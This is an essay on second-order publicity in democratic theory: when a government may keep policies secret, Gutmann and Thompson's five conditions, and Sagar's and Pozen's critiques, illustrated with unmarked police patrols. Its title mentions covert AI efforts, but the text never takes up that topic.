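# Second-order publicity: when a democracy may keep a policy secret, and whether a covert AI effort could qualify

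## Publicity, secrecy and democratic accountability

Second-order publicity is openness about a decision to keep something secret. A government that practises it withholds a fact or plan but tells its citizens that it is doing so, what kind of thing it is withholding, why, and under what rules. The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson set out the idea in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), and Thompson returned to the subject in a 1999 article. They were addressing an old problem in democratic theory. Citizens can hold officials to account only for what they know about, but some policies that citizens want stop working once everybody knows about them.

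Suppose a town council, after a public debate about speeding, votes to have the police patrol the main roads in unmarked cars. The council announces the patrols but doesn't publish which cars the police will use, on which roads or at what hours, because drivers would then slow down only where and when they expected a patrol. At the end of the year, the police report how many drivers they stopped and how the number of accidents changed.

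*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) gives the usual explanation of why the police owe residents a report, which treats representative government as a relation between a principal and an agent. Citizens give representatives the power to make laws and policies on their behalf, and the representatives must account for how they use it. To object to a policy and get a response, citizens have to know both what their representatives are doing and why. Residents who know that the police are using unmarked cars, but not whether they are looking for speeding drivers or following the mayor's opponents, cannot judge whether to approve or complain. Publicity, in the sense used here, means that citizens know a policy and the reasons for it, and can challenge both.

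In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson (1999) argues that the conflict between secrecy and democracy "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself" (quoted in Sagar, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, 2007), rather than from outside demands such as those of the army or the intelligence services. Citizens cannot evaluate certain policies because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process" (quoted in Chinen, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, 2009). Thompson also held that a strong case for secrecy may rest on the same grounds that people give for openness. For example, if a town's residents vote for police patrols, that vote is why the police owe them an account. It is also why the police should keep the roster secret, since publishing it would undo what the residents voted for.

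Chinen describes a version with far more at stake. Citizens need an accurate picture of the world to consent meaningfully to what their government does, but some of the necessary information comes from sources that are lost once exposed. The codebreakers reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor faced this problem. Disclosing what they read risked losing access to later messages, and with it the means of assessing how the danger developed. A rule that forbids secrecy when it impairs consent and permits it otherwise cannot settle such cases, because disclosure may leave the public less informed later.

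### What citizens lose when officials keep secrets

Citizens ordinarily oversee a government through elections, public opinion and public debate, and Sagar argues that each of these requires access to information. This is clearest for elections, which the economist Joseph Schumpeter valued as the best available test of the aptitude and skill of those who govern. If an incumbent's record is secret, voters cannot apply that test and rivals cannot criticize the record. A challenger for the town council who suspects that the patrols are mostly in one poor district cannot make that a campaign issue if only the police know where the cars go.

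Public opinion can check a government only if people can form it independently of that government. Sagar cites a study of half a century of American opinion data in which the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro concluded that central control of information about foreign affairs had allowed successive administrations to lead the public rather than follow it. The finding may not carry over to other fields, because a government has few competitors as a source of news about foreign affairs. The town's police would find it harder to lead residents, who see the roads every day and know people who have paid fines. Chinen also considers the objection that some people keep their opinions whatever the facts, so withholding facts changes little. He answers that citizens who take part in a public discussion would still be unlikely to accept a government's silence about something that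 could have changed their minds.

Secrecy damages debate in a different way, because officials can use secret evidence to support their arguments. When Alberto Gonzales, then the US Attorney General, defended warrantless surveillance of communications, he called the programme "extremely helpful in protecting America" from terrorist attacks but said he could give no public examples because it was highly classified. Listeners can neither confirm nor rebut such evidence. They may distrust Gonzales because officials have deceived the public before, but Sagar thinks that distrust cannot be a general policy. A public that allows its government to keep secrets has already accepted that some information should stay hidden, so it contradicts itself if it then disregards that information because it is hidden.

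The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much can depend on evidence the public cannot check. The Bush administration argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein's government was developing weapons of mass destruction and had ties to terrorists who had attacked the United States. The invasion cut short a vigorous debate over these claims, and both turned out to be untrue. Chinen, who retells the episode from Gutmann and Thompson's later work, compares it to contracts, where an agreement does not bind a person if the other side improperly withheld relevant information from her, because she has not really assented. On this view, a government that hides facts that undercut its case damages both the quality of the decision and its standing to act in the public's name.

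### Kant's test and Bentham's demand

The modern discussion draws on two older principles that people often confuse. Immanuel Kant stated one of them in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the agent acts, is "incompatible with publicity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) reads this as a hypothetical test. An official must ask whether the principle could survive exposure to an ideal, rational public, but may never have to disclose it to a real one. The test is also purely negative, since a principle that passes may still be wrong on other grounds. It applies only to the principle, so the particular action and the official's actual motives can stay hidden.

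Kant's own illustrations complicate this somewhat. In one, a large state wants to absorb a small neighbour that divides its territory. It cannot say so, since small states would then unite against it, and Kant takes this as a sign that the principle is illegitimate. His reasoning is that publicity would frustrate the plan, which is different from an ideal public rejecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a large state that expects nobody to intervene could announce the same plan and carry it out, and the plan would be no more just. A just action can also fail this test. Police who announce the day of a raid on the local mafia will find nobody to arrest, yet the raid is not unjust. Publishing the town's roster would likewise defeat its purpose, but the patrols would not suffer if the local newspaper printed the principle that police may watch the roads from unmarked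 cars at unannounced times. The result therefore depends a good deal on how broadly one states the principle.

Jeremy Bentham, the English jurist and utilitarian, wanted information to be actually disclosed to the public. He wrote in *The Principles of International Law* that secrecy in the foreign department "ought not to be endured in England". WIST's online collection *Quotations by* cites a line from his essay "On Publicity" that calls secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and therefore no system for a regular government. He allowed exceptions, which raises the question of when a secret kept under one should end. Present-day freedom-of-information laws let a government withhold only what it has a legitimate reason to withhold, an approach Sagar traces back to Bentham.

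Suppose a police chief in the same town sends out unmarked cars without telling anyone. If asked, she could defend the principle to any reasonable audience. She passes Kant's test but fails Bentham's, because the residents have nothing to inspect and no occasion to ask. Under Kant's principle, the official can do all the judging in her own head, so much depends on her honesty and imagination, whereas Bentham's requires actual citizens to examine what she has done. The legal philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects the two by observing that officials are more likely to choose policies that could withstand publicity if they expect that the policies will have to.

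Second-order publicity combines elements of Bentham's and Kant's views. Officials must actually disclose something, as Bentham wanted, but they disclose the decision to keep a secret and the rules for keeping it, which is closer to Kant's general principle than to the roster.

### Shallow and deep secrets

First-order secrecy is the concealment of a policy's content or of the process that produced it. In the patrol example, the roster is content, and the meeting at which the police chose the roads is process, which they might also want to keep private. Second-order publicity is openness about the secrecy itself. The council provided it by announcing the patrols, giving the reason and saying which facts it would hold back. Gutmann and Thompson's conditions for acceptable secrecy build on this separation of a policy from its details, and on citizens having the chance to decide on the policy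 beforehand and review the details afterwards. The law professor Barry Friedman draws a similar line in *Secret Policing* (2016), arguing that the police must keep certain operational details from the public, but that policy for the police should be set through democratic governance.

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended second-order secrecy on principle. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he held that secrecy can sometimes make an act right that would be wrong if done openly, and that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He feared that ordinary people would apply the doctrine too widely. For instance, he thought that if they came to see lying as sometimes legitimate, the sentiment that restrains them from lying would weaken. His objection shows that openness at the second level needs its own argument.

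The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele draws a related distinction between shallow and deep secrets in *Legal Secrets* (1988), a book about disputes between private parties. She defines a secret as information that one person intentionally conceals from another, the "target". *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) explains the distinction with an employee whose boss held a closed meeting to discuss her performance. The discussion is a shallow secret if she knows about the meeting but not what people said there, and a deep secret if she doesn't know there was a meeting.

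Scheppele thought the difference was moral as well as descriptive. The employee who knows of the meeting can ask about it, press a colleague, look for another job or decide to leave the matter alone. The employee who doesn't know of it has none of these choices, however alert or clever she is, and she cannot seek redress afterwards. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust and that the law should require their disclosure unless there are compelling reasons against it. The presumption can be overridden, and a deep secret may be kind, as with a surprise birthday party.

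Gutmann and Thompson extended the distinction from private dealings to the state. Citizens who know that a secret exists can at least challenge its keepers and demand disclosure, but when the secret is deep they are "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers". The town's roster is a shallow secret, while the patrols of the chief who told nobody are a deep one until somebody recognises a car. Pozen, a legal scholar, treats depth as a matter of degree, which suits large governments better than a sharp line does.

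A shallow secret can still fall short of second-order publicity, however, which requires officials to state the reasons for a policy and the rules that govern it. On Scheppele's account, a secret is shallow when the target has "some shadowy sense" that she lacks information. Suppose that residents have noticed the same grey saloon behind several speeding fines and have begun to talk. The patrols are now a fairly shallow secret, but nobody has told the residents why the cars are there, who approved them or what the officers may do with what they see. The residents have grounds for suspicion but know too little to argue with the policy.

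### Legitimacy and justification

Whether a secret is justified depends on whether keeping it is good or necessary, while its legitimacy depends on whether those who keep it had the right to make that decision for everyone else. For Chinen, legitimacy concerns whether citizens have a moral obligation to obey, or at least respect, their government's decisions.

A policy can be justified by its results without being properly authorized, and vice versa. If deaths on the road fall by half under the chief who acted alone, her patrols may well be justified, but a resident can be glad of them and still ask who gave her the authority. Suppose instead that the council debates the patrols, votes for them and announces them, and they have no effect on speeding. They were a poor use of police time, but the council was entitled to make that mistake, and the remedy is to vote the other way next year.

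Much of the writing on state secrecy deals only with justification. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, observes that most defenders of secrecy treat openness as the norm in democratic government and allow secrecy as an exception, out of practical necessity, when its consequences clearly outweigh the benefits of openness. Defences that start from democratic principles are rare, and she lists Thompson's among them.

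Some defenders of secrecy argue that survival is itself a democratic good, one that can outweigh citizens' right to govern themselves and hold officials accountable. The Blog of the APA (2026) discusses the writer Gabriel Schoenfeld's defence of the deep secrecy around the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Schoenfeld calls self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". The argument has force, because a democracy that does not survive cannot be accountable to its citizens. But someone still has to weigh survival against citizens' rights. The Blog of the APA replies that if a government claims authority to set aside, in an emergency, the principles that normally limit its power, it must be able to point to other principles that permit this. The size of the danger helps show that secrecy was necessary, but it does not by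 itself show that officials had the right to make that judgement for everyone else without telling them it was being made.

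## Thompson and Gutmann: secrecy the public has agreed to

Gutmann and Thompson would have citizens make that judgement before the secret begins and review it after the secret ends. In between, officials may withhold the details. A government that follows this procedure can defend a secret by citing what the public agreed to, whereas Schoenfeld's government can cite only the danger.

Thompson complained in his 1999 article that most writing on government secrecy dealt with laws, abuses by individual officials or particular practices, and neglected the underlying democratic values. This section takes its wording of that article and of the third chapter of *Democracy and Disagreement* from Sagar, Pozen and Chinen, who quote the main passages of both.

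### Why imagined consent is not enough

The argument starts from the idea that people who make rules for everyone owe the others reasons. In a later book, quoted by Chinen, Gutmann and Thompson write that people who want to justify imposing their will on you "must give reasons that are comprehensible to you". A town that fines a driver owes her such a reason even if she voted against the patrols. They argue that when a government gives a false reason for war, as happened over Iraq, it also casts doubt on whether it respects its citizens.

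An official who cannot give her reasons in full may rely on hypothetical consent, asking herself whether the public would agree. The police chief who acted alone might reason that residents hate speeding, have complained about it for years and would obviously agree.

Pozen has some sympathy with officials who think this way. He says only someone with a severe view of democracy would condemn officials for going ahead if they have the legal power to act and persuasive grounds for believing that people would have agreed. But his sympathy doesn't extend to deep secrets. An official who has hidden a policy's existence has no good way to check her guess about public opinion, because anything she did to check it would make the secret shallower.

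Even if the chief correctly guesses that residents would accept the patrols, she misses any conditions they would set if they had a real say, because she has imagined only their answer to her question. They might accept the patrols only if the cars cover every district, only for a year, or only if officers don't use the stops to search for drugs.

Residents also never get to argue with the chief. Gutmann and Thompson object to reasoning that "neglects the contribution of publicity to the desirability of the policy", and Pozen uses the phrase to criticize officials who assume they already know which outcome is best. A public argument about the patrols might bring up the new school on the main road or the cheaper option of speed bumps, and residents might change their minds. So even if the chief is right about what they think today, she could be wrong about what they would have decided after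 that argument.

### The Heisenberg problem

The obvious alternative, asking the public about a secret, can destroy the secret. Thompson calls this problem the "Heisenberg uncertainty principle", after the rule in quantum physics that the more exactly one measures a particle's position, the less exactly one can know its momentum. If the council held a vote on next week's roster, it would get real consent, but the roster would no longer be any use. Fully informed consent to a secret is therefore impossible, and a theory that required it would rule out all secrecy.

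Gutmann and Thompson's solution is to change both what the public is asked and when it is asked. Pozen divides such an arrangement into three stages. At Time One, the people decide how much openness to give up, and of what kinds. At Time Two, officials act, and citizens may be unable to tell whether they approve of officials' particular actions. At Time Three, citizens find out what officials did and judge it. In the town, residents agree to unmarked patrols in January, the police run them all year, and the report comes out in December.

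Residents who agreed in January might still want to stop the patrols in June if they could see them. Pozen regards this as one case of a puzzle found in every constitutional democracy, where a people that claims to rule itself also accepts laws that stop it from doing what it wants at a given moment. The comparison is fair but slightly too favorable to secrecy, since anybody can read a constitution at any time and see what it forbids. It also depends on the first decision being reasonably clear. Pozen cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that appeals to an earlier commitment lose their use when it is "unclear or controversial what the people have committed themselves to". If the January motion allowed the police only to take "appropriate measures" on the roads, the residents agreed to very little in particular, and the police can't claim much authority from it.

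If the grant is explicit, officials keep to it, and a review follows, Pozen thinks the arrangement should count as a victory for democracy rather than something a democracy has to tolerate.

### The five conditions

Gutmann and Thompson compress the test into a few sentences on a single page. Set out separately, its conditions are these:

1. There is a real need for secrecy, because the policy or the process behind it would fail if the details were public.
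2. Only the details are secret. Citizens know the policy itself.
3. The secrecy is not itself a secret. Citizens know that officials are withholding details.
4. Citizens have a chance to decide in advance whether the policy is justified.
5. Citizens can review the details after officials have carried out the policy.

Sagar quotes the last four nearly word for word. The first comes from the argument leading up to them, where Gutmann and Thompson allow secrecy for policies that could not work without it. If the council hid the roster because the cars spent most afternoons parked behind the station, it would be protecting itself from embarrassment.

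Withholding election results until the polls close is a familiar practice that meets all five. Pozen gives it as an example of a secret that is good for democracy. Early figures could sway people who have yet to vote. Everybody knows that officials are holding back the count and why, the rule was in place before the election, and the figures come out the same night.

A government can meet one of conditions 2 and 3 and fail the other. Suppose the council announces the patrols and publishes a roster that omits two of the cars without saying so. Residents know the policy and believe they know the details, so they don't ask for more. Gutmann and Thompson add that a deep secret does further damage by making related information less likely to come out. Residents who have never heard of unmarked cars will not ask about the overtime bill, or wonder why the same neighbour has paid three fines.

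The fourth condition does not specify what counts as a "chance to decide". Sagar reads it strictly. He says a government that wanted secret prisons would need citizens' approval for the general policy, though it need not discuss any one prison. But the quoted words require only an opportunity, which an open debate followed by an election might provide without a vote on the prisons themselves. Sagar also doubts that officials would give reasons specific enough to restrain them.

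Either way, citizens still have a say after the first decision. Gutmann and Thompson want them "ultimately to decide whether the secret should be kept". Residents who grow uneasy in June can press the council to open the roster early or call off the patrols without waiting for the December report, and the council should have to answer them.

The secret prisons also show that the five conditions concern only the legitimacy of keeping a policy secret, not the policy itself. Suppose a frightened public debated the prisons, approved them and later read a full account of what went on inside. The government would have met every condition, but the prisoners would still have the same complaint against it.

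Under the fifth condition, review comes after officials have implemented the policy, but the wording sets no date for the review and no maximum length for the secrecy. A time limit is therefore not a separate condition of the test. It is one way to moderate secrecy, by shortening it, and it is useful because a fixed date makes it harder for officials to put off the review. The secrecy must still end at some point, since citizens cannot review details that stay hidden for good.

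The phrase "after it is implemented" works best for policies that end. A town that renews its patrols every January never finishes the policy, so the sensible reading is that the police should report at intervals, on patrols old enough for disclosure to do no harm. Sealed juvenile records are harder to fit to the condition. Pozen mentions them as another secret that many people would consider good for democracy, because they let a young person who has committed a minor offence enter adulthood without the stigma. Nobody wants a court to unseal each file later for the public to inspect, so if condition 5 is to allow this practice, "the details" must mean something like how many records the courts seal and for which offences. That stretches the wording, but a literal reading would forbid a kind of secrecy that few people object to.

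### General and particular secrets

Conditions 2 and 4 both rely on the difference between a kind of secret and a particular secret. Citizens can decide that officials may keep a certain kind of secret and let officials choose which facts of that kind to withhold, as the town does with the patrols and the roster.

Personal data shows how secrecy and publicity can fit together. As Pozen observes, people who worry about privacy want the government to say as little as possible about the addresses and social security numbers in its files, and as much as possible about its rules for collecting and sharing them. The government can do both because the rules contain no personal data.

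The same division applies to secrecy about how officials reach decisions. Gutmann and Thompson describe "secrecy in the service of deliberation", meaning closed discussions that let officials think more freely than they would in front of an audience. Most people would defend such meetings by their results. Gutmann and Thompson suggest that better discussion inside government can also serve democratic values, even if it somewhat weakens discussion outside, and Pozen finds this plausible. He adds that officials can speak candidly in private without concealing that they are meeting. The public knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private conference, and this doesn't seem to harm their discussions. Officials who also hide the meeting itself will struggle to show that they need to.

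General agreement is a weaker justification for a secret that works against one person in particular. Pozen thinks the democratic case for secrecy is strongest when the secret is general in character and its keepers sincerely and reasonably believe the public would want it kept. He contrasts this with criminal trials. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must hand over evidence that might clear a defendant, even if she has no way of knowing it exists. If voters approved a law letting prosecutors withhold such evidence, the law would be public and the defendant would know in general terms that the prosecution might be hiding something, but other people's agreement to the law would be little comfort to her.

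### Policies that need obscurity

Thompson admits that some policies and processes will not fit this scheme. They "require obscurity", he writes, because even general, second-order publicity about them would stop them from working. He gives no examples, so Pozen supplies two.

In the first case, the CIA is planning to assassinate the prime minister of a foreign country, and nobody outside the agency except a few White House officials has reason to suspect it. Almost any hint would help the target. If a newspaper reported that the government was considering covert action against some unnamed foreign leader, thousands of readers could start listing likely victims and methods. The prime minister's intelligence service would reexamine odd events it had ignored, and people who disapproved could try to delay or stop the plot. By staying silent, the CIA would lose outside advice, but Pozen remarks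 that it probably doesn't need any for assassinations.

In the second example, no one acts in bad faith. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, learns that a previously unknown virus has broken out in one part of the country. Its staff don't yet know how severe the virus is or how it spreads. Even a vague warning would let people take precautions, but it could also set off a panic and stigmatize those who are ill. The agency has a rigorous internal process for such outbreaks, which it has never made public, and it decides to say nothing for a while. If the virus turns out to be harmless to everyone else, that decision will look right.

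Both examples rest on the idea that people can assemble small disclosures into a picture of the whole, as intelligence agencies do with one another's scraps of information. American officials call this the mosaic theory. Pozen accepts that it is sometimes true but points out that it has no natural limit, since almost any fact might be the piece an adversary was missing. An agency that withholds the pieces from its enemies also withholds them from its own citizens and allies, who might have put them together in a way that improved the policy.

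The CDC probably doesn't need obscurity in the outbreak case. Congress could pass a law allowing the agency to study a new disease for, say, two weeks before announcing it, and the agency could publish its criteria for doing so. The law wouldn't cause panic, because it would name no virus. People would have to live with knowing that official silence does not always mean safety, but it is better for them to learn this from a law than from a scandal. The law would also address Pozen's main complaint, which is that the CDC takes the decision for itself when it tells neither the White House nor Congress nor the public. The agency knows a great deal about how early and late warnings affect public health, but it has no special skill in weighing those effects against everything else that people care about.

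The assassination is a harder case. A published rule that the CIA may kill foreign leaders would put every foreign leader on guard. American and international law already prohibit such killings, although lawyers argue over what counts as assassination. Pozen gives this as one reason the plot is such a deep secret. He predicts that if the CIA told several Justice Department lawyers, they would object and try to have it called off. So the plotters are hiding the plot from their own government's lawyers as well as from the prime minister's bodyguards, and condition 1 is hardly meant to cover secrecy needed to avoid the law.

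Suppose, though, that some lawful and important policy would fail if the public knew even its general outline. It would meet condition 1 but fail conditions 3 and 4, so by Gutmann and Thompson's test the public has not authorized it. Thompson's concession that certain policies need secrecy to work doesn't change that result, because the need doesn't by itself give officials a right to keep them secret. On this reading of the theory, officials must either give the policy up or admit that they are acting without democratic authority.

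Pozen argues that officials could not escape this choice by having the people vote, once and openly, to let the president keep deep secrets whenever he thinks best. Citizens would be agreeing to actions that they could neither learn about nor influence, which he compares to voting to give up the right to vote. He also doubts that such a statute would have limits clear enough to count as law. This seems right for a permission without limits. A statute that confined the power to a stated purpose, ended it after a year and required a judge to see each use would be different, but secrets under it would no longer be completely deep. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's defence from another direction, examining whether the authority that democratic states already have extends to secret acts.

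Pozen is left with an argument from necessity, in which officials break a basic rule of democracy so that democracy can survive. He regards this as a plea that the secret was the lesser evil, not as a democratic justification for it. Officials who make this argument are in the same position as under Schoenfeld's, except that they now concede that they lack the public's authority. They can still tell the public afterwards what they did. In 1975, a US Senate committee published an account of the CIA's leading role in several plots to assassinate foreign leaders, so Americans could eventually judge the plots. But judging them afterwards was not the same as having agreed to them, and the public does not authorize an official's actions by forgiving her.

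The claim that a policy needs obscurity also deserves some suspicion, because the people who make it are usually the ones who want the secret. They assume that they will decide better without outside criticism and that their goal is the right one. Pozen thinks both assumptions are weak, since small closed groups are prone to bias and groupthink. He also suggests, more tentatively, that very deep secrets may be more likely to leak, because an official who objects to one may have nobody to tell except the press, whereas she could discuss a shallow secret with many colleagues without revealing its contents. Thomas Tamm, the Justice Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme, appears to have been in that position. One leak does not establish a pattern, and Pozen acknowledges that it would be very hard to measure how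 the depth of secrets affects policy, because researchers can study only the secrets that have come out.

### Bruno's extension of the argument

Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a Harvard dissertation that Thompson supervised, also holds that secrecy and openness can rest on the same grounds. He calls them a "democratic dyad", meaning complementary practices that can each strengthen self-government. In his abstract, he derives both from the ideals of representation, liberty and equality. These ideals create duties of transparency for public and private actors and permit concealment in some settings, including deliberation and dissent, though neither the duties nor the permissions are absolute.

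This is broader than Gutmann and Thompson's test, which is about what governments may hide from citizens. It also seems to base the permission on something other than a prior public decision, and the inclusion of dissent suggests why. Chinen notes that oppressed groups often need secrecy to hold together and organize, and such a group could hardly ask the majority in advance for permission to meet in private. Condition 4 makes sense for officials who act in the public's name, but much less for people trying to resist them.

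Bruno is also more sceptical about what disclosure achieves. He argues that talk of "transparency" became common only in the previous 25 years and brought some dubious assumptions with it, including that governments should disclose as much as possible and that disclosure prevents misrule more or less automatically. He opens with an episode from September 2016, when the FBI had just published records of its investigation into Hillary Clinton's handling of classified information, "in the interest of transparency". Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ask why the same principle did not apply to the bankers whom the FBI had decided not to recommend for prosecution after the 2008 financial crisis. The FBI had not explained why it should publish one set of files and not the other. Bruno sees here a constant temptation to favour secrecy when one's own side holds power and openness when the other side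 does.

Deciding in advance, as condition 4 requires, is a partial remedy for that temptation. Suppose Congress had already settled when the FBI should publish the files of a closed investigation. Its members would still have argued about the rule, probably along party lines, but they would have chosen it without knowing whether the next file would be Clinton's or a banker's.

Bruno thinks mandatory disclosure is rarely enough, even when the rule is a good one. He proposes adversarial practices, in which people actively contest secrets that officials cannot justify, and he stresses the work of interpreting whatever is revealed. This matters for condition 5, which gives citizens the opportunity to review a policy but cannot make them use it. The town's police might publish a ten-thousand-row table of every stop they made during the year, and residents might still need a reporter or a rival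 candidate to tell them that most of the stops were in one poor district.

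## Sagar: why public agreement may not restrain officials

The political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts that citizens can authorize secrets. In a letter printed in Goldsmith (2014), *Critical Comments by Rahul Sagar on My Post on Kinsley*, he gave the example of nuclear launch codes. He wrote that Americans surely want the president to keep the codes secret, and he cited Thompson's idea of democratic secrecy to explain why this public support makes the secrecy legitimate.

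Sagar disagrees with Gutmann and Thompson about enforcement. An official who wants to ignore their conditions also controls most of the information that would show she had ignored them. Sagar made this argument in his 2007 article and developed it in a book, *Secrets and Leaks* (2013).

### Who judges the cost of explaining

Sagar first points out that secrecy can't be limited to what national security requires unless somebody estimates how much harm a disclosure would do. The public can't make that estimate without seeing the information, so democracies leave it to the executive, the branch whose honesty is in question. He compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence".

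Gutmann and Thompson ask officials to give reasons for a secret, not the secret itself, but this may not solve the problem because reasons can do harm too. Sagar's example is the "black secret", whose existence officials will neither confirm nor deny because either answer could weaken the intelligence it protects. Suppose a reporter asks an intelligence agency whether it is reading a certain embassy's cables. If the agency says no whenever the answer is no, and otherwise declines to comment, the embassy will know what "no comment" means and change its codes. The agency therefore has to decline to comment every time, and it can't explain why it did so in a particular case without giving the same clue.

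So somebody also has to estimate the harm of giving reasons, and Sagar expects the same officials to do it. They can then avoid the test by refusing to give reasons because, they say, any reason would reveal too much. If citizens insist, officials can give a reason so general that it rules out very little, such as the need to protect "sources and methods".

Judges can't easily fix this. Some people want courts to make officials explain why admitting that a programme exists would be harmful. According to *Secrets and Leaks*, Manosevitz's review of the book for the CIA's journal, Sagar answers that an official could hardly give that explanation in public without compromising the details.

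Sagar argues that a rule citizens agreed to in advance may do little to restrain officials. Citing an earlier book by Thompson himself, he says people can rarely settle objectively whether a particular case falls under a general rule. He adds that most people will sacrifice their other preferences if they believe their society's survival is at stake. Officials can therefore claim necessity to set aside nearly any rule, and the intelligence that would show whether they are being honest is secret. If the town council lets the police use traffic patrols to search for drugs only in an emergency, and only the police know what the emergency is, the restriction gives residents little protection.

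Vague reasons are the less serious problem, because citizens can see that they are vague. Posner, in *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*, a review of Sagar's book, describes "meta-oversight," in which voters who don't know what a president has done can still punish him for claiming too much secrecy. This depends on the president claiming secrecy openly. With a deep secret, voters don't know that a reason is missing, so they can't punish him for withholding it.

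### Overseers and later review

Citizens could instead appoint legislators or judges to inspect secrets for them. The Freedom of Information Act already lets American judges examine a classified record afresh and decide whether the government may withhold it, but they seldom overrule the government. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court called the intelligence director's decisions "worthy of great deference" because he, unlike judges, knows the whole picture. Legislators depend on the executive to tell them what there is to oversee.

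Sagar treats these as practical defects that better institutions could repair, and he notes that Germany, Norway and Canada give their overseers more access. His main objection would apply even to well-informed overseers. In *The Federalist* No. 26, Alexander Hamilton argued that a legislature would surely have at least one member discerning enough to detect a conspiracy and honest enough to warn the voters. That argument works for open legislatures, but a member of a secret committee who warns the voters is leaking. The committee therefore needs a rule for deciding what to disclose, such as a majority vote. A majority from the president's party may protect him, while an opposition majority may release information that embarrasses him and hide its own embarrassments.

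Citizens can't tell whether either of these things is happening. Sagar credits Thompson with the point that they lack the information they would need to trust overseers rationally. Nor could the public check whether an independent regulator was fair. Sagar also cites a 2006 Council of Europe report, which found that some European states had colluded in unlawful American transfers of detainees, while others had tolerated or ignored them. Europe's more extensive oversight hadn't prevented this.

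Sagar concludes that overseers move the danger of abuse from one set of officials to another. That may be true, but oversight can still help, because an abuse is harder to hide when two groups must keep silent instead of one. He accepts that oversight may sometimes work, but adds that citizens won't know when it has.

Some evidence suggests that officials check one another more than Sagar expects. In a Lawfare review of Sagar's book, also titled *Secrets and Leaks*, the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood (2014) gives figures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, an executive-branch body that hears disputes over classified documents. Between 1996 and 2012, the panel completely overturned the agency's decision in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned it in another 41%. However, a document can reach the panel only if somebody knows enough to ask for it, so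 we can learn little about deep secrets from these figures.

Review after the event avoids some of these difficulties because it can take place in public. Bentham, whom Sagar treats as the source of this idea, argued that the harm from disclosing a secret ends at some point, whereas the public always benefits from being able to judge its officials. But Bentham admitted that in defence and foreign relations it was hardly possible to say when that point would come. In practice the executive decides when it has come, because it controls declassification. An administration that has abused its power can therefore delay the review by saying that disclosure would still be dangerous.

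A new administration may be no more forthcoming than the last. President George W. Bush issued an executive order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of former presidents, shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release. Historians expected those papers to cover the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials had secretly sold arms to Iran. Bush's father and senior members of Bush's own administration had been involved in the affair.

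Even so, Sagar thinks later review can sometimes work. The American investigation of Iran-Contra and Britain's Scott Inquiry into arms exports to Iraq both had some success because public controversy forced the executive to cooperate. But controversy can fade before an inquiry finishes, and it can't begin until the public learns something about what officials did.

Aftergood gives examples of officials opening files that Sagar's account suggests they would keep closed. In the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary ended decades of secrecy about the American nuclear weapons complex. Congress passed a law in 1992 that led to the release of millions of pages about President Kennedy's assassination, many over the objections of the agencies that had classified them. Aftergood complains that Sagar never asks what made such disclosures possible. The disclosures show that an executive does not always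 protect its predecessors, but the Kennedy records came out almost thirty years after the events. Such delays matter to Sagar because he worries, following Tocqueville, that democracies learn from their mistakes but often too late.

### Leaks as the working check

Americans did have timely debates about warrantless surveillance, the secret transfer of prisoners and interrogation methods at Guantánamo Bay. Sagar observes that in each case they first learned the facts from newspapers, which got them from officials who broke the rules. He calls this "circumvention", because the official and the reporter go around the executive's control of information. Of the checks he considers, only this one doesn't rely on the executive's good faith.

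The law can't simply permit leaking, however. If it did, the government would be authorising some officials to keep a secret and others to reveal it. Leakers therefore stay anonymous, and readers can't check an anonymous official any better than a named one. Judith Miller of the *New York Times* used anonymous sources in her reports on Iraq's weapons programme, which helped make the case for war. Other journalists later exposed the weakness of her sourcing, so Sagar thinks competition among reporters may offer some protection. But voters choose neither the leaker nor the reporter, and he finds no way to make their power democratically legitimate.

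In his book, Sagar asks when an official may nevertheless be morally justified in breaking the law. He sets five conditions. The leak must:

1. reveal an abuse of public authority;
2. rest on clear and convincing evidence;
3. pose no disproportionate threat to public safety;
4. be as limited in scope and scale as possible; and
5. be made publicly, so that people can judge the leaker's motives.

He makes an exception to the last condition for "gross wrongdoing", such as the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because having to give their names would deter even well-meaning officials. He thinks leaks should remain illegal and the government should pursue leakers without fully succeeding. He calls his conclusion "bitter medicine".

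In 2013, soon after Sagar wrote these conditions, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a huge collection of documents about the agency's surveillance. Aftergood thinks Snowden met most of the conditions and perhaps all of them. Shafer, in *Live and Let Leak*, thinks he failed most of them. Sagar told Noden (2016), in *Politics*, that he had some sympathy for Snowden but believed Snowden had done the country great harm.

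Shafer and Aftergood agree that Snowden had good evidence, since he had the NSA's own documents. They disagree about whether he revealed an abuse. Aftergood says people widely regarded the bulk collection of telephone records as one. Shafer, who dislikes the programme, says it can't count as an abuse because the president, the responsible members of Congress and a special court had all approved it. They also interpret the publicity requirement differently. Aftergood thinks Snowden satisfied it by giving his name, though he considers Snowden's flight from prosecution a serious breach of faith that the conditions fail to address. Shafer thinks a leaker must also accept punishment, which Snowden avoided by going to Russia.

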